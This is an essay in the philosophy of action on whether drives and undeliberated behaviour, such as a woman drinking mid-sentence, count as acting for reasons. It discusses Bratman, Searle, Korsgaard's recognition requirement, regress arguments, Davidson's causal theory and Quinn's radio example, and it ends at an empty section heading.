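# Whether behaviour without deliberate intention counts as acting for reasons

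## Drives, intentions and reasons

Philosophers of action ask what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen to them, and which actions people perform for reasons. The clear cases are deliberate, as when a man weighs the cost of a cab against the slowness of the bus, decides on the cab, and takes it because it is quicker. But people also scratch their heads, change gear and walk familiar routes without deciding to, and philosophers disagree about whether they do these things for reasons.

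Suppose a woman has been talking for an hour in a warm room and is thirsty. In the middle of a sentence, she reaches for a glass of water, drinks, and goes on talking. She doesn't stop to think about drinking, and five minutes later she may not remember it. Thirst plainly explains what she did. The dispute is over whether she drank for a reason, in the same sense that the man took the cab for a reason.

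### What "without deliberate intention" can mean

The phrase "without deliberate intention" can mean that someone acted without deliberating, without an intention formed beforehand, without awareness, or without any intention at all, and these meanings are easy to confuse.

Deliberation is thinking in order to decide what to do. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman imagines having chosen the theatre over a piano concert and then learning, on the way in, that a string quartet is playing nearby. He could stop and think again. People in his position usually walk on out of habit, since nobody can regularly stop to deliberate about whether to deliberate. A theatregoer who walks on does not deliberate at that moment, but he formed an intention earlier and knows what he is doing.

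A person can also act without forming an intention beforehand. In *The content of intentions*, Pacherie (2000) retells John Searle's example of sitting in a chair thinking about a philosophical problem, then suddenly getting up and pacing the room. Searle hasn't planned to get up, but getting up is still something he does, and he may be fully aware of doing it.

Awareness is a separate matter. Lumer's *Automatic Actions* (2017) includes among its everyday examples a man twisting his beard, who might well be surprised to hear that he is doing it. People also sometimes know what they are doing without knowing what set it off. In one experiment that Lumer describes, participants were told to press a button as soon as they saw a signal. The experimenters flashed a black disc very briefly and masked it with a black ring that stayed up longer, so participants afterwards reported seeing only the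 ring. They nevertheless pressed about 160 to 165 milliseconds after the disc, whatever the delay before the ring, and about as fast as people shown a single signal. They had a prior intention to press at the signal but were not aware of the disc they responded to.

Finally, some behaviour has no intention behind it, such as blinking at an oncoming ball. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) compares the blink with reaching up to catch a ball that someone unexpectedly throws to him. The catch, unlike the blink, seems to him intentional, but he is unsure whether it involves an intention to do anything, and he leaves the question open.

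The woman with the glass did not deliberate and had formed no intention beforehand. Her awareness of what she was doing was a matter of degree. If asked mid-swallow what she was doing, she could presumably answer, though the question would interrupt her. Whether she had any intention at all depends on what an intention is and how it differs from the other states that move people to act.

### Drives, urges, desires and intentions

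Thirst is a drive, a motivational state that pushes toward a kind of behaviour without any decision or plan. An urge is more specific and immediate, a felt push to do something now, which the agent may resist. In *Urges*, the philosopher Ashley Shaw counts thirst among the states that involve urges, along with itches, fear of a stalking predator and the habit of checking one's phone. On Shaw's account, urges prompt behaviour, arise without being chosen and can persist despite attempts to control them. They can be conscious, but Shaw distinguishes an urge from the feeling of it, which allows for unfelt urges.

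The woman certainly has the drive to drink, but it is less clear that she feels an urge. If a surgeon had told her to drink nothing before an operation, she would feel a pull toward the glass whenever she noticed it. Because nothing holds her back, she drinks before there is much to feel. If people feel urges mainly when something delays their actions, then the absence of felt urges in smooth, unreflective behaviour is no evidence that the behaviour lacked motivation.

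"Desire" is a more difficult term because philosophers use it in two senses. In the broad sense, someone desired to do something if anything at all moved her to do it. Shaw gives the example of someone who intentionally puts on a hideous uniform, and so desires to wear it in the broad sense but not in the ordinary, narrower one. Shaw notes in an earlier paper that the broad sense includes urges, preferences and even intentions. In this sense it is trivially true that the woman desired to drink, and little follows from it. The narrower claim that she wanted a drink has more content, though theorists disagree about whether wanting is a disposition to pursue a goal, a feeling, or a representation of something as rewarding.

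An intention moves a person to act in a way that desire alone, however strong, does not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Juan Piñeros Glasscock and Sergio Tenenbaum describe a man who wants clean teeth and believes that he must see a dentist to get them. He can remain in that condition for months, and sets off only when he intends to go. Desires can also conflict without being irrational. Bratman wants to play basketball today and to finish his paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both.

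Bratman builds his theory of intention on this difference. To intend something is to be settled on it, which shapes later thinking. In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get to the airport. His intentions also limit the options. He rules out an afternoon limousine because he intends to meet an old friend that afternoon, and weighs speed against cost only for the cab and the bus, which he could take after the meeting. He does not reconsider whether to fly on Sunday unless something relevant changes, and Bratman calls this resistance to reconsideration "a defining feature" of intention. Intentions are useful because thinking takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance, and because people need to rely on earlier decisions to coordinate their actions with one another's and with their own future actions.

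In *The Will*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers proposes a mechanism for this staying power. Intentions are "cold" states, without feeling of their own, but once active they direct attention and memory toward whatever serves them and suppress competing plans. A student who recalls that she meant to study starts wondering where the textbook is and feels less drawn to the video game. A drive does not work this way. The woman's thirst does not settle whether to drink or rule out other plans for the evening, and she would forget it if the conversation became gripping enough.

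### Intending something while doing it

Bratman concentrates on plans for the future as a matter of method, but he accepts that a person can also intend to do something now. The woman could therefore have intended to drink without having a plan of this sort. Searle develops the point by distinguishing a prior intention, which represents the goal before the action starts, from an intention in action, which causes the bodily movement and guides it until the action is complete. When people deliberate, they usually form a prior intention. *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of university course notes on Searle, gives "trying" as the nearest ordinary word for an intention in action.

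As Pacherie explains Searle's theory, all actions have intentions in action, which need not be conscious, but only some have prior intentions. When Searle gets up and paces, he has an intention in action but no prior intention. The same goes for the woman. Her hand opens to the width of the glass, she tilts it just far enough to drink, and she stops when she has had enough. Something guides her movements toward an end, and on Searle's theory it is an intention.

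In *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, John McDowell (2011) gives a simpler account than Searle's of how an intention to act later is related to the intention in acting. Suppose a pedestrian waits on the kerb, intending to cross when the light turns green. For Searle, when the light changes, this prior intention starts to produce new intentions to move the legs. For McDowell, the pedestrian has the same intention throughout, first as a plan to cross and then in the crossing itself. Both accounts allow an intention to begin with the action itself, which is all the drinking case requires.

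Bratman suspects that Searle is using the word "intention" for two different things. One of Searle's main examples is William James's case of a patient whose arm has lost all feeling. The patient is asked to close his eyes and raise the arm. He tries, but someone holds it down without his noticing, and when he opens his eyes he is astonished to find that it has not moved. The case makes it plausible that acting involves some inner effort or willing in addition to the movement. Bratman objects in a footnote that identifying this willing with an intention is a further step, and he can find no argument for it. An intention has to fit with one's other intentions, and it is not obvious that a willing does.

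Bratman uses an example to show that the difference between doing something intentionally and intending to do it matters. Someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying in each to steer a missile into a target. He knows that the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but hitting either earns a reward, and both games are hard, so it makes sense to try for both. He hits the first target through skill, in the way he was trying to. Surely he hit it intentionally. If that required intending to hit it, then he also intended to hit the second target, since he was trying just as hard for that one. He would then have had two intentions that he knew could not both succeed, which is irrational, yet his strategy was sensible. So he hit the first target intentionally without, strictly, intending to hit it. A critic may reply that all he did intentionally was hit one target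 or the other. Bratman answers that the player used his sight of that particular target to guide his aim and to know when to stop.

If that is right, the woman may have drunk intentionally even though none of her intentions was to drink. Other philosophers would not frame the question in terms of mental states. Kieran Setiya's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intention* (2009) describes Michael Thompson's view, developed from Elizabeth Anscombe's work, that intending to do something is simply being on the way to doing it. In *The Myth of a State of Intending*, Russell (2021) argues that even the coordination Bratman describes does not require a state of intention.

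None of this settles whether the woman had a reason. Setiya also discusses Anscombe's observation that a person can do something intentionally but for no particular reason. Someone doodling on an envelope is not doodling by accident, but may have no answer when asked what it is for. The woman's drinking could also be intentional but for no particular reason.

### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

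Maria Alvarez distinguishes three things philosophers mean by "reason" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reasons for Action*. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not the agent knows it. A motivating reason is the consideration for which the agent acts. An explanatory reason is anything that explains why the behaviour happened, including causes the agent never considered.

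Othello kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful. Her innocence is a normative reason to spare her, and nothing counts in favour of killing her. Othello's motivating reason is her infidelity, even though she has not been unfaithful. His motivating reason is the supposed infidelity rather than his belief in it, because when he kills her he is thinking about what he supposes she has done, not about his own state of mind. His belief does explain the murder, as does the lie Iago told him.

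Jonathan Dancy, whom Alvarez quotes, warns against treating normative and motivating reasons as two sorts of thing. We can ask whether a consideration favours an action and whether it moved the agent, and the same consideration can answer both questions. A government may tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, which is also a good reason to tax them. It may also tax them because a few of its politicians have money in a low-sugar drinks firm.

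For the woman with the glass, the normative question looks easy. She is thirsty and the glass holds water, so she has a good reason to drink from it. The question is harder if she is wrong about what the glass holds. In a case from Bernard Williams, a man who has ordered a gin and tonic is handed petrol and ice. Some philosophers hold that he has no reason to drink it, others that his reasonable mistake gives him one. The explanatory question is easy too, but an explanation of why she drank may not give her reason for drinking. She may have drunk because she had a salty lunch, which explains her thirst and so her drinking, even if the lunch was not a consideration she acted on. When people say that she drank because she was thirsty, they could mean that thirst was a cause operating on her, like the lunch. Or they could mean that her reason for reaching was that there was water there to quench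 her thirst.

Even a strong drive does not obviously supply a reason of this kind. *On the rational impotence of urges* discusses Warren Quinn's well-known example of a man with a brute urge to turn on every radio he sees. The urge would explain why he turns one on, but intuitively it gives him no reason to. Thirst differs from Quinn's urge in that drinking does the thirsty person some good. That difference is relevant to whether there is a reason to drink, but it does not settle whether the woman drank for that reason.

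Acting without deliberation does not by definition rule out acting for a reason. Alvarez describes a motivating reason as a premise in the practical reasoning, "if any", that leads to the action, which allows that there may have been no such reasoning. Philosophers disagree about what must be true of the woman for her to have drunk for a reason. Some require that she recognised the reason as a reason, others that a desire and a belief of hers caused the drinking, others that she could say why she drank, and others that she would have acted differently had the reasons been different. A fifth group holds that much behaviour like hers is done for no reason.

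### What turns on the answer

The same question arises about conduct that matters more than drinking. Suppose a passer-by snatches a stranger's child back from the kerb without a moment's thought. People will praise him warmly if he did it because the child was in danger, but hardly at all if his arm merely jerked. Some philosophers hold that only intentional actions reflect the self, and that people are passive in what they do from habit, skill or emotion. Carruthers rejects both claims in *Which actions?*. Christine Korsgaard takes the opposing side. According to Elijah Millgram's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, she holds that an action is a person's own only when the person as a whole produces it, rather than some part of her psychology. Korsgaard aims partly to explain how people can hold one another responsible. Anyone who shares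 that aim has to say whether the woman as a whole produced the drinking or only her thirst did.

Courts face a version of the same problem. Criminal guilt commonly requires intent or negligence, and knowledge of what one was doing. Lumer imagines a fare dodger who slips past the ticket barriers by routine, without a conscious thought. He then pleads that because he acted automatically, he had no intention, so he did not do it for a reason and is not responsible. Few would want that plea to succeed. Lumer answers that most automatic behaviour is intentional because it can be traced to intentions formed earlier. Habits that people pick up naturally are the exception, but Lumer argues that people can be responsible even for what they do out of these habits. The woman may well drink out of such a habit.

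Some agents may never deliberate. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum compare a fire burning a log, a cat stalking a bird and a person knitting a sweater. The cat acts in a sense that the fire does not, but a tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle holds that only creatures with reason can act as the knitter does. If acting for a reason requires reflection, the woman in mid-sentence has more in common with the cat than that tradition suggests, and if it doesn't, the cat may have reasons too.

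In *Remarks on intentions* (1979), prompted by Searle's work on the subject, the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed that artificial intelligence researchers begin by looking for the simplest circumstances in which a concept like intention is useful. In his example, an air traffic controller asks a pilot "what are your intentions" and learns that the pilot wants to cross the controlled airspace on the way to Palo Alto. The controller can act on that answer without any theory of the pilot's mind, and could do the same if a program were flying the plane. It is harder to say whether the program would have its own reasons for going to Palo Alto. Anyone who thinks that the woman drank for a reason, but that a program could not act for one, has to identify something that she had while talking about her sister's house and that the program would lack.

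## The view that a reason must be recognised as a reason

Christine Korsgaard's condition for acting for a reason is among the most demanding that philosophers have proposed. She holds that people act for a reason only if they recognise some consideration as a reason and this recognition moves them to act. McAninch (2014) calls this the guidance condition in *Acting for a Reason and Following a Principle*, and sets out Korsgaard's case for it before arguing against it.

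### Why recognition seems necessary

Korsgaard thinks that a rational agent has to see for herself how her belief bears on her desire, so that what she does is "the expression of her own mental activity". It is not enough that the desire and the belief cause the action and make sense of it. She borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, in which conditioning has left a man with an odd response: when he is thirsty and thinks he is looking at a pencil sharpener, he puts a coin in it. His desire and belief cause the action, but they do nothing to make it rational. If he had instead been conditioned to hold a glass under a running tap when he wanted water and believed that this would get him some, he would have done the sensible thing, but only because he was lucky in his conditioning.

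Korsgaard (2009), in *The Activity of Reason*, traces the requirement to a form of self-consciousness that she thinks other animals lack. On her account, an animal perceives things as already calling for a response, such as food as something to eat or a predator as something to avoid, and these perceptions cause it to act. Human beings also notice what their perceptions incline them to do. A hiker who meets a bear feels a pull to run, as a deer would, but he is aware of the pull and can ask whether to go along with it. Korsgaard calls this gap between inclination and action "reflective distance". Because of it, the hiker has to endorse the inclination before he can act on it. If he does, what would otherwise have only caused him to run becomes his reason for running.

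His endorsement also lets the running come from him as a whole, as Korsgaard requires of any action that is a person's own. A twitch comes only from a muscle, and a slip comes from the ice. If fear moved the hiker's legs whether or not he endorsed running, his flight would be more like a slip, and it would make little sense to ask him to justify it.

Another argument for recognition, independent of ownership, starts from the fact that there are usually several reasons for doing what a person does, and he acts on only some of them. In *Two kinds of purposive action*, Butterfill imagines that Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. She may love lilies, or she may dislike them but enjoy getting flowers. Either fact would justify the purchase, so the argument asks for an account of what makes one of them Ashwin's reason. Butterfill argues that believing a fact and acting on that belief is not enough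 to make it one's reason. In another example, Richard wants a subordinate to think well of him. He believes that she is very rich, and also that rich people are above being impressed by favouritism. His belief that she is rich, together with his wish for her good opinion, drives him to favour her anyway. Her being rich is not his reason for favouring her, even though he does it because he believes that she is rich.

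Butterfill concludes that an agent's awareness of a fact can make it his reason for an action only if he sees how the fact could justify that action. The example of Richard doesn't quite establish this. In Richard's own view, favouring a rich woman is self-defeating, so it is no surprise that her wealth isn't his reason. Most undeliberated behaviour is different, because the agent has never considered how the fact bears on what he is doing.

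### Two kinds of purposive action

People often act with a clear purpose without thinking about why the action serves it. Butterfill accounts for this by dividing purposive action into two kinds. In what he calls information-based but unreflective action, the agent uses information intelligently to achieve a purpose but cares only about the outcome. In action done for reasons, the agent is also in a position to care whether the action is reasonable. The agent is aware of his reasons as reasons, and this awareness helps cause the action.

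Running for the last bus can be an unreflective action. The runners might be trying to reach the doors before they close, or hoping that the driver will see them and wait. Butterfill thinks it more likely that they have neither thought in mind and feel only dismay at missing the bus. There may still be a particular fact without which they would not have run, but although this fact explains their running, they were not aware of it as a reason.

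A person can begin acting for a reason partway through an activity. In another of Butterfill's examples, Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows what the kiss is for, but not whether it should console him because her lips are soft or because a kiss shows that she is on his side. When she works this out and carries on kissing him, she begins acting for a reason.

Butterfill's condition does not require the agent to have his reasons at the front of his mind, or to have being reasonable as one of his goals. An honest person's concern for integrity shows in how she pursues her other goals, and Butterfill thinks a concern for reasonableness works the same way. People who act for reasons usually feel that their actions make sense and know that they could explain them. They tend to notice this feeling only when it is missing, as when someone wonders why he just did something.

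One might object that this awareness merely accompanies behaviour that would have been the same without it. Butterfill answers with another case. Tom is driving Ayesha and wants to impress her, so he overtakes recklessly, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. He is irrational rather than misinformed, because he falls short of a standard that he himself accepts. An account that mentioned only his purpose and what usually serves it would miss this. The case shows that people who are aware of reasons can fail in a way that a rat cannot. It is weaker evidence that awareness of reasons produces behaviour, since Tom overtook recklessly despite his awareness.

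### The regress argument

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder (2012) argue that acting for a reason does not require deliberation. People deliberate, and stop deliberating, for reasons. A juror deliberates because the judge has told her to, and a shopper stops comparing kettles because the shop is about to close. If people had to deliberate before doing anything for a reason, the juror would first have to deliberate about whether to deliberate. She would do that for a reason too, so she would have to deliberate about it beforehand, and so on without end, and she could never begin. Since jurors do deliberate for reasons, the requirement must be false.

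A defender might relax the requirement and allow the deliberation to have taken place long ago. Perhaps a man who locks his front door every morning without thinking does it for a reason because he once thought the matter through. This may explain how he locks the door for a reason, but he was also acting for a reason when he first thought about locking it, and on this view that required some earlier deliberation. If we go back far enough, we reach the first time he deliberated about anything, which had no deliberation before it.

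It also doesn't help to say that the man who locked the door could have deliberated, and would have decided to lock it if he had. That imagined deliberation supports his action only if he would have conducted it for reasons, which on this account depends on yet another deliberation he could have carried out, and so on. Although nobody has to carry out this endless series, it never explains what acting for a reason consists in. Besides, a deliberation that never took place cannot have moved him to turn the key. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that people must be able to think and act for reasons through processes that are not themselves deliberate, and that these processes are ubiquitous.

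This does not yet count against Korsgaard, who requires recognition but not deliberation. Peter Railton (2004) raises the same kind of problem for recognition. McAninch illustrates it with someone who wants more satisfying work and believes that a new job would provide it. On Korsgaard's view, if the desire and the belief simply cause her to start looking, she is blindly conditioned to look. To act for a reason, she must also judge that they give her one. But some other attitude may have produced that judgement without her recognising it as a reason for the judgement. In that case the judgement just happened to her, as the desire and the belief might have. If she must also recognise a reason for the judgement, that recognition could just happen to her too.

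### Replies to the regress

Korsgaard regards reasoning as a kind of action and concedes, in a passage that McAninch quotes, that a regress "obviously threatens". To stop it, she appeals to what she calls constitutive principles, which describe an activity and also set the standard for doing it well. Swimmers, for example, propel themselves through water. Someone who splashes about without getting anywhere is swimming badly, but she still counts as swimming because she is trying to propel herself. Korsgaard thinks that action as such has principles of this sort, including the principle of taking the means to one's ends. That principle guides the job-seeker's judgement that she has a reason to look. Since anyone who acts is following it, the job-seeker doesn't need a further reason to follow it.

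McAninch asks what following such a principle involves. If the job-seeker must recognise that looking for work accords with the principle, and that this is a reason to look, then the regress continues, much as in Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but won't draw the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise that permits the step, and then he wants another premise to permit that one. Alternatively, the job-seeker might follow the principle without recognising it as a reason. McAninch finds some evidence that Korsgaard holds this view, since she describes a principle as embodied in the way a person sees certain considerations as reasons. But then the job-seeker can be fully active without recognising what guides her, and it is no longer clear why she has to recognise her reasons.

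One could accept the difference and say that reasons need recognition but fundamental principles do not. McAninch answers that this would let back in the luck that Korsgaard wanted to rule out. A person's judgements might match the principle every time by accident, just as conditioning might happen to send a thirsty man to the tap. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the pencil sharpener example. It has less force against someone who requires recognition in order to settle which consideration Ashwin acted on, because "take the means to your ends" was never one of the considerations that might have been his reason.

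A more promising reply is that recognition is not a separate step. Korsgaard (2008), in *Acting for a Reason*, describes being moved by a reason as a response that includes a consciousness of its own appropriateness. The hiker is moved to run by the bear as something worth running from, without first feeling afraid and then judging that the bear is a reason to run. Fix, in *Intellectual Isolation*, defends a related view, on which practical reason is the human kind of will. He opposes dividing practical thought into a judgement about what one should do and a decision to do it, as if people had to make up their minds twice. If recognising a reason is not a prior act, the agent needs no further reason for it, and the regress cannot start.

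Opponents of this view point to people who act against their own judgement, like the man in Fix's example who thinks he should work on his paper but goes dancing instead. R. Jay Wallace takes such cases to show that judging and choosing are distinct capacities. They do show that a person can choose something other than what he judges best. But the dancer presumably finds something appealing in dancing, such as the fun, and can recognise that as a reason while thinking it weaker than his reason to work.

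Railton's worry also has a form that doesn't involve a regress. Upbringing might have instilled the hiker's whole response, including his sense that running is appropriate, which raises the question of why having that sense makes the action any more his. Korsgaard can reply that someone who is aware of an inclination is able to reject it. But then this ability is what matters, and a person may have it without using it.

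Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, weakens the requirement further. He points out that people form many judgements without setting out to, and that they hardly ever think about whether something is a reason: "We usually reason with reasons, not about them." For Schlosser, taking something as a reason depends on being disposed to offer it when justifying the action. Suppose Pete locks the door out of habit when he leaves the house, without thinking about it. Even if he started as a child because he was told to, he now locks it for a reason if he is disposed to give one and that disposition helps, in the right way, to cause what he does. Having a disposition isn't something a person does for reasons, so the account avoids a regress. The causal condition is hard to verify, however, because Pete may have a good justification ready that has nothing to do with why he locks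 the door.

McAninch would drop the requirement but keep the idea that made it attractive, that people can answer for what they do. In his example, Robert keeps putting off his annual check-up. Skin cancer runs in his family and he is afraid of bad news, but he tells himself that he is too busy. When his spouse confronts him, he realises that he was delaying out of fear, rejects this as a bad reason and books the appointment. Robert could answer for his behaviour even though he had not recognised why he was avoiding the doctor. A second man, Frank, also admits that his fear is a bad reason but remains too frightened to go. McAninch thinks that both men acted for a reason but that only Robert is answerable. The examples separate answerability from recognition, but McAninch assumes, rather than shows, that fear was Robert's reason and not just the explanation of his delay.

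The regress defeats the requirement that agents deliberate before every action, and the requirement that they perform a separate act of recognition which must itself be done for a reason. If recognition can simply occur to people, the regress stops, but then Korsgaard can no longer complain that desires and beliefs simply occur to them. Versions of the view that make recognition part of being moved, or a standing disposition, escape the regress but still need an argument in their favour. Arpaly and Schroeder restate their argument in *In Praise of Desire*. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the argument "somewhat inconclusive" because opponents have several defences left.

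### Infants, animals and the thirsty woman

Korsgaard accepts that animals act. As Kohler (2021) explains her view, every action combines an incentive with a principle, and an animal's principles are its instincts. A frightened person, unlike a frightened animal, can refuse to treat the danger as a reason to hide, fight or run. Fix similarly says that his cat can act in ways that are good for it, but not because they are good for it. Butterfill says that infants, like dogs and rats, act intelligently and respond to reasons, but "never knowingly".

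A baby who crawls round a sofa to get a ball and a father who walks round it to fetch the same ball are both taking a sensible route to something they want. If acting for a reason requires recognising it as a reason, only the father can be going round the sofa for a reason, which is a real drawback of the view. Defenders can reply that they are not calling the baby's behaviour mindless, only denying that she can ask whether to go on with it. On Schlosser's version, children can meet the requirement fairly early, since a child can be disposed to give reasons well before she has reflected on whether they are good ones. The problem also arises for adults, because the father may be thinking about work and giving no more thought to his route than the baby does.

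The woman who drank mid-sentence is in much the same position. She did not stop to judge that her thirst was a reason to drink, but only the versions of the view that the regress defeats require her to. On the remaining versions, she drank for a reason if some sense that drinking was reasonable, or a readiness to justify it, helped cause her to reach for the glass. If thirst and the sight of the glass would have made her reach for it in the same way without either, she drank on purpose and sensibly, but not for a reason.

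## The view that a desire and a belief are enough if they cause the action

In a 1963 paper, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that people act for a reason when a desire, or some other favourable attitude, combines with a belief to cause what they do. On this view, the woman need not have any sense that drinking was reasonable. The paper opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), and in later papers in the collection he revises the view and admits that part of it resists definition. Many philosophers at the time denied that reasons could be causes. They took causal claims to depend on general laws, and nobody needs a law of human behaviour to know why a friend has crossed the road. Davidson agreed that we can give people's reasons without knowing any laws, but he thought these explanations were still causal.

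### Primary reasons

Suppose a cook adds sage to a stew. On Davidson's account, she does it for a reason if she has a favourable attitude toward actions of some kind, such as improving the stew, and believes that adding sage is an action of that kind. He calls the attitude and the belief together the "primary reason" for the action, and holds that the primary reason causes it.

The desire can be almost any attitude that inclines a person to act. Davidson includes moral views, economic prejudices, urges and passing fancies, and a person can have such an attitude without thinking that the action is worth doing. In his example, a man has a yen all his life to drink a can of paint, but never thinks it would be worth doing, even when he gives in. The belief can be equally simple, and noticing or remembering something is enough. A drive can therefore be one of the two parts of a reason. Thirst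 alone favours no particular movement, but in someone who has noticed a glass of water in front of her, it favours reaching for the glass.

The desire and the belief have to fit together. Davidson imagines flipping a switch to turn on a light and, without knowing it, alerting a prowler. He has done only one thing, which we can describe either as flipping the switch or as alerting the prowler. His wish for light gives his reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the prowler, because he had no idea that anyone was there. The man who puts a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink fails the same condition. He believes that the object is a pencil sharpener, but not that putting a coin in it will get him a drink. So he has no primary reason, even though a desire and a belief of his cause the action.

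A person can also have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason. Davidson discusses a driver who raises his arm as he approaches a turn, knowing that he ought to signal. The driver has a reason to raise his arm, but he may have been waving to a friend. For Davidson, his reason for raising it depends on which attitude and belief made him do so. Davidson could likewise say that Ashwin's reason for buying Sarah lilies was whichever fact figured in the belief that made him buy them.

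On this view, acting for a reason does not require deliberation. In a paper from 1978, Davidson says that people who act intentionally need only have attitudes and beliefs from which they could have reasoned that the action was desirable, had they been aware of them and had the time. The cook can therefore act for a reason while thinking about something else. The view also avoids the regress about deliberation. Davidson does not count coming to have a desire or a belief as something a person does, so there is no earlier action for which the cook would need an earlier reason.

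Anscombe's doodler says that he is doodling for no reason. Davidson suggests he means that he has no reason beyond wanting to doodle. This allows Davidson to define intentional actions as the ones that people do for reasons. But we may then learn little from being told that someone acted for a reason, since anyone who does something on purpose wants to do it in the broad sense of "want". Most of the theory's content is in the claim that the desire caused the action.

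### The climber who lets go

A desire and a belief can fit what someone does, and cause it, even though he did not act for a reason. In Davidson's example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that he could get rid of them by loosening his hold. This desire and belief would give him a reason to let go, but they unnerve him so much that his hold loosens without his choosing to let go or doing so intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

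The causal chain can also go wrong outside the body. Davidson borrows a case from Daniel Bennett in which a gunman shoots at a man and misses widely, but the shot stampedes some wild pigs, which trample the man to death. The gunman wanted the man dead and his attempt killed him, yet it seems wrong to say that he killed him intentionally. David Armstrong proposed that an act is intentional only if events roughly follow the course the agent had in mind, and the gunman expected the bullet to kill the man. Davidson isn't sure whether this proposal works for the gunman, but it doesn't help with the climber, who lost the weight just as he expected to, by loosening his hold.

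Davidson argues that requiring the desire to be rid of the weight to first produce a desire to let go would not solve the problem. We would still have to say how the second desire must open the climber's hands, since it could unnerve him just as the first did. Requiring an intention has the same problem. In an example from Harry Frankfurt, a man at a party plans to spill his drink as the signal for a robbery to begin. When the moment comes, he is so nervous about it that his hands shake and the drink spills. He doesn't spill it intentionally, even though he intended to spill it.

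Some causal theorists answer that the intention must cause the movement directly, with no nervousness in between. But nerve signals always come between an intention and the movement of a hand. To explain why a fit of trembling stops the movement from being an action and nerve signals don't, we already need to know what it is for someone to control his hand. Frankfurt concluded that people act when they guide their movements, whatever started them. A causal theorist can borrow this idea and require the desire and belief to go on guiding the movement until it is finished. This separates the climber from someone who lets go on purpose, but it relies on a notion of guidance that is close to what causal theorists set out to explain.

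In 1963 Davidson thought it possible to say, without circularity, what "the right way" for a desire and a belief to cause an action was. Ten years later he still believed that reasons are causes, but wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way. A complete definition would amount to a law, because anyone who met its conditions would always act. If we state the law in terms of desires and beliefs, we have to add escape clauses, such as that the person has no overriding desire, and the only sign that a desire is overriding is that the person acts on it. Even then the law would fail, because people sometimes have the right desire and belief and never put the two together. If we state the law in physical terms instead, we may avoid the escape clauses, but Davidson argues that no strict laws connect the physical with the mental.

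*On deviant causal chains* argues that causal theorists can do without a general criterion. That seems reasonable for the climber, since nobody thinks he let go for a reason. It is less satisfactory for undeliberated behaviour, where people disagree about the cases and would like a criterion to settle them.

### The man who turns on radios

Davidson puts urges on the same list as moral principles, and Warren Quinn's radio example shows why one might object. Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. He cannot see how this state gives him even a weak reason to turn on a radio, even when doing so has no drawbacks. He says turning one on would be sensible only if he thought it would lead to something good or away from something bad.

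Quinn is asking about normative reasons, and people often act for bad reasons, as Othello did. But the example of the radio man is also a problem for Davidson's account of motivating reasons. Davidson says that we give someone's reason only if we identify something he saw, or thought he saw, in the action. Othello thought that killing his wife was a fitting response to her betrayal. The radio man sees nothing in turning on radios, and a patient whose urge was produced by a surgeon with an electrode might see nothing in acting on it. Either these people lack the favourable attitude Davidson requires, or they can have a primary reason while seeing nothing in what they do.

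Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, take the first option and argue that the radio man has no real desire. They accept that he acts intentionally, since he would enter a room because he believed there were radios in it, and would stay out if he believed they were wired to explosives. But if he asked himself why he kept turning radios on, he could find nothing good about it. He would even have to learn about his disposition by watching himself. They think he lacks any tendency to feel attracted to turning on radios. They hold that basic desires, the ones people have for no further reason, always provide reasons for action. Since the radio man's state provides none, they conclude that it isn't a desire. Quinn had left open whether it was one.

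This reply treats supplying reasons as part of what a desire is, but the most widely held theory of desire does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Desire* (2009), that theory identifies a desire for something with a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The radio man has such a disposition. But the theory has difficulties too, and the entry gives an example from Dennis Stampe. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, and the belief makes her so nervous that she tends to serve that way, though she doesn't want to double fault. Nervousness affects her serve as it affected the climber's grip, so anyone who defines desire as a disposition to act also has to say what counts as "the right way".

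Pineda-Oliva (2021) defends the disposition theory. He holds that the radio man does have a desire, which explains his behaviour as desires usually do. The man turns on radios, and he argues that the example seems odd only because the man does this for its own sake. People do other things for their own sake, such as following a bird's flight with their eyes. Pineda-Oliva also changes the example so that the man is disposed to seek out noise. When he enters a quiet room, he turns on a radio, opens the windows or starts singing. Now his behaviour has an obvious purpose, and few people would hesitate to say he wants noise.

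The new example is easier to accept partly because we assume the man likes noise. If he felt nothing when the room was loud, and saw nothing good in it, Quinn could ask his question again. Pineda-Oliva admits that the birdwatcher may see some good in watching, while the radio man sees none in his radios. He attributes this to the strange way the radio man acquired his desire. It seems more natural to say that the birdwatcher has something the radio man lacks, whether or not we reserve the word "desire" for it.

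Thirst is like the birdwatcher's desire in this respect, because thirsty people find water attractive, though they need not feel the attraction when they act. Smithies and Weiss describe someone who hates the taste of tomatoes and fills a plate at a salad bar while engrossed in conversation. This person can leave out the tomatoes for a reason without thinking about them. It is enough that the thought of eating one would revolt them.

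### Anger, grief and photographs

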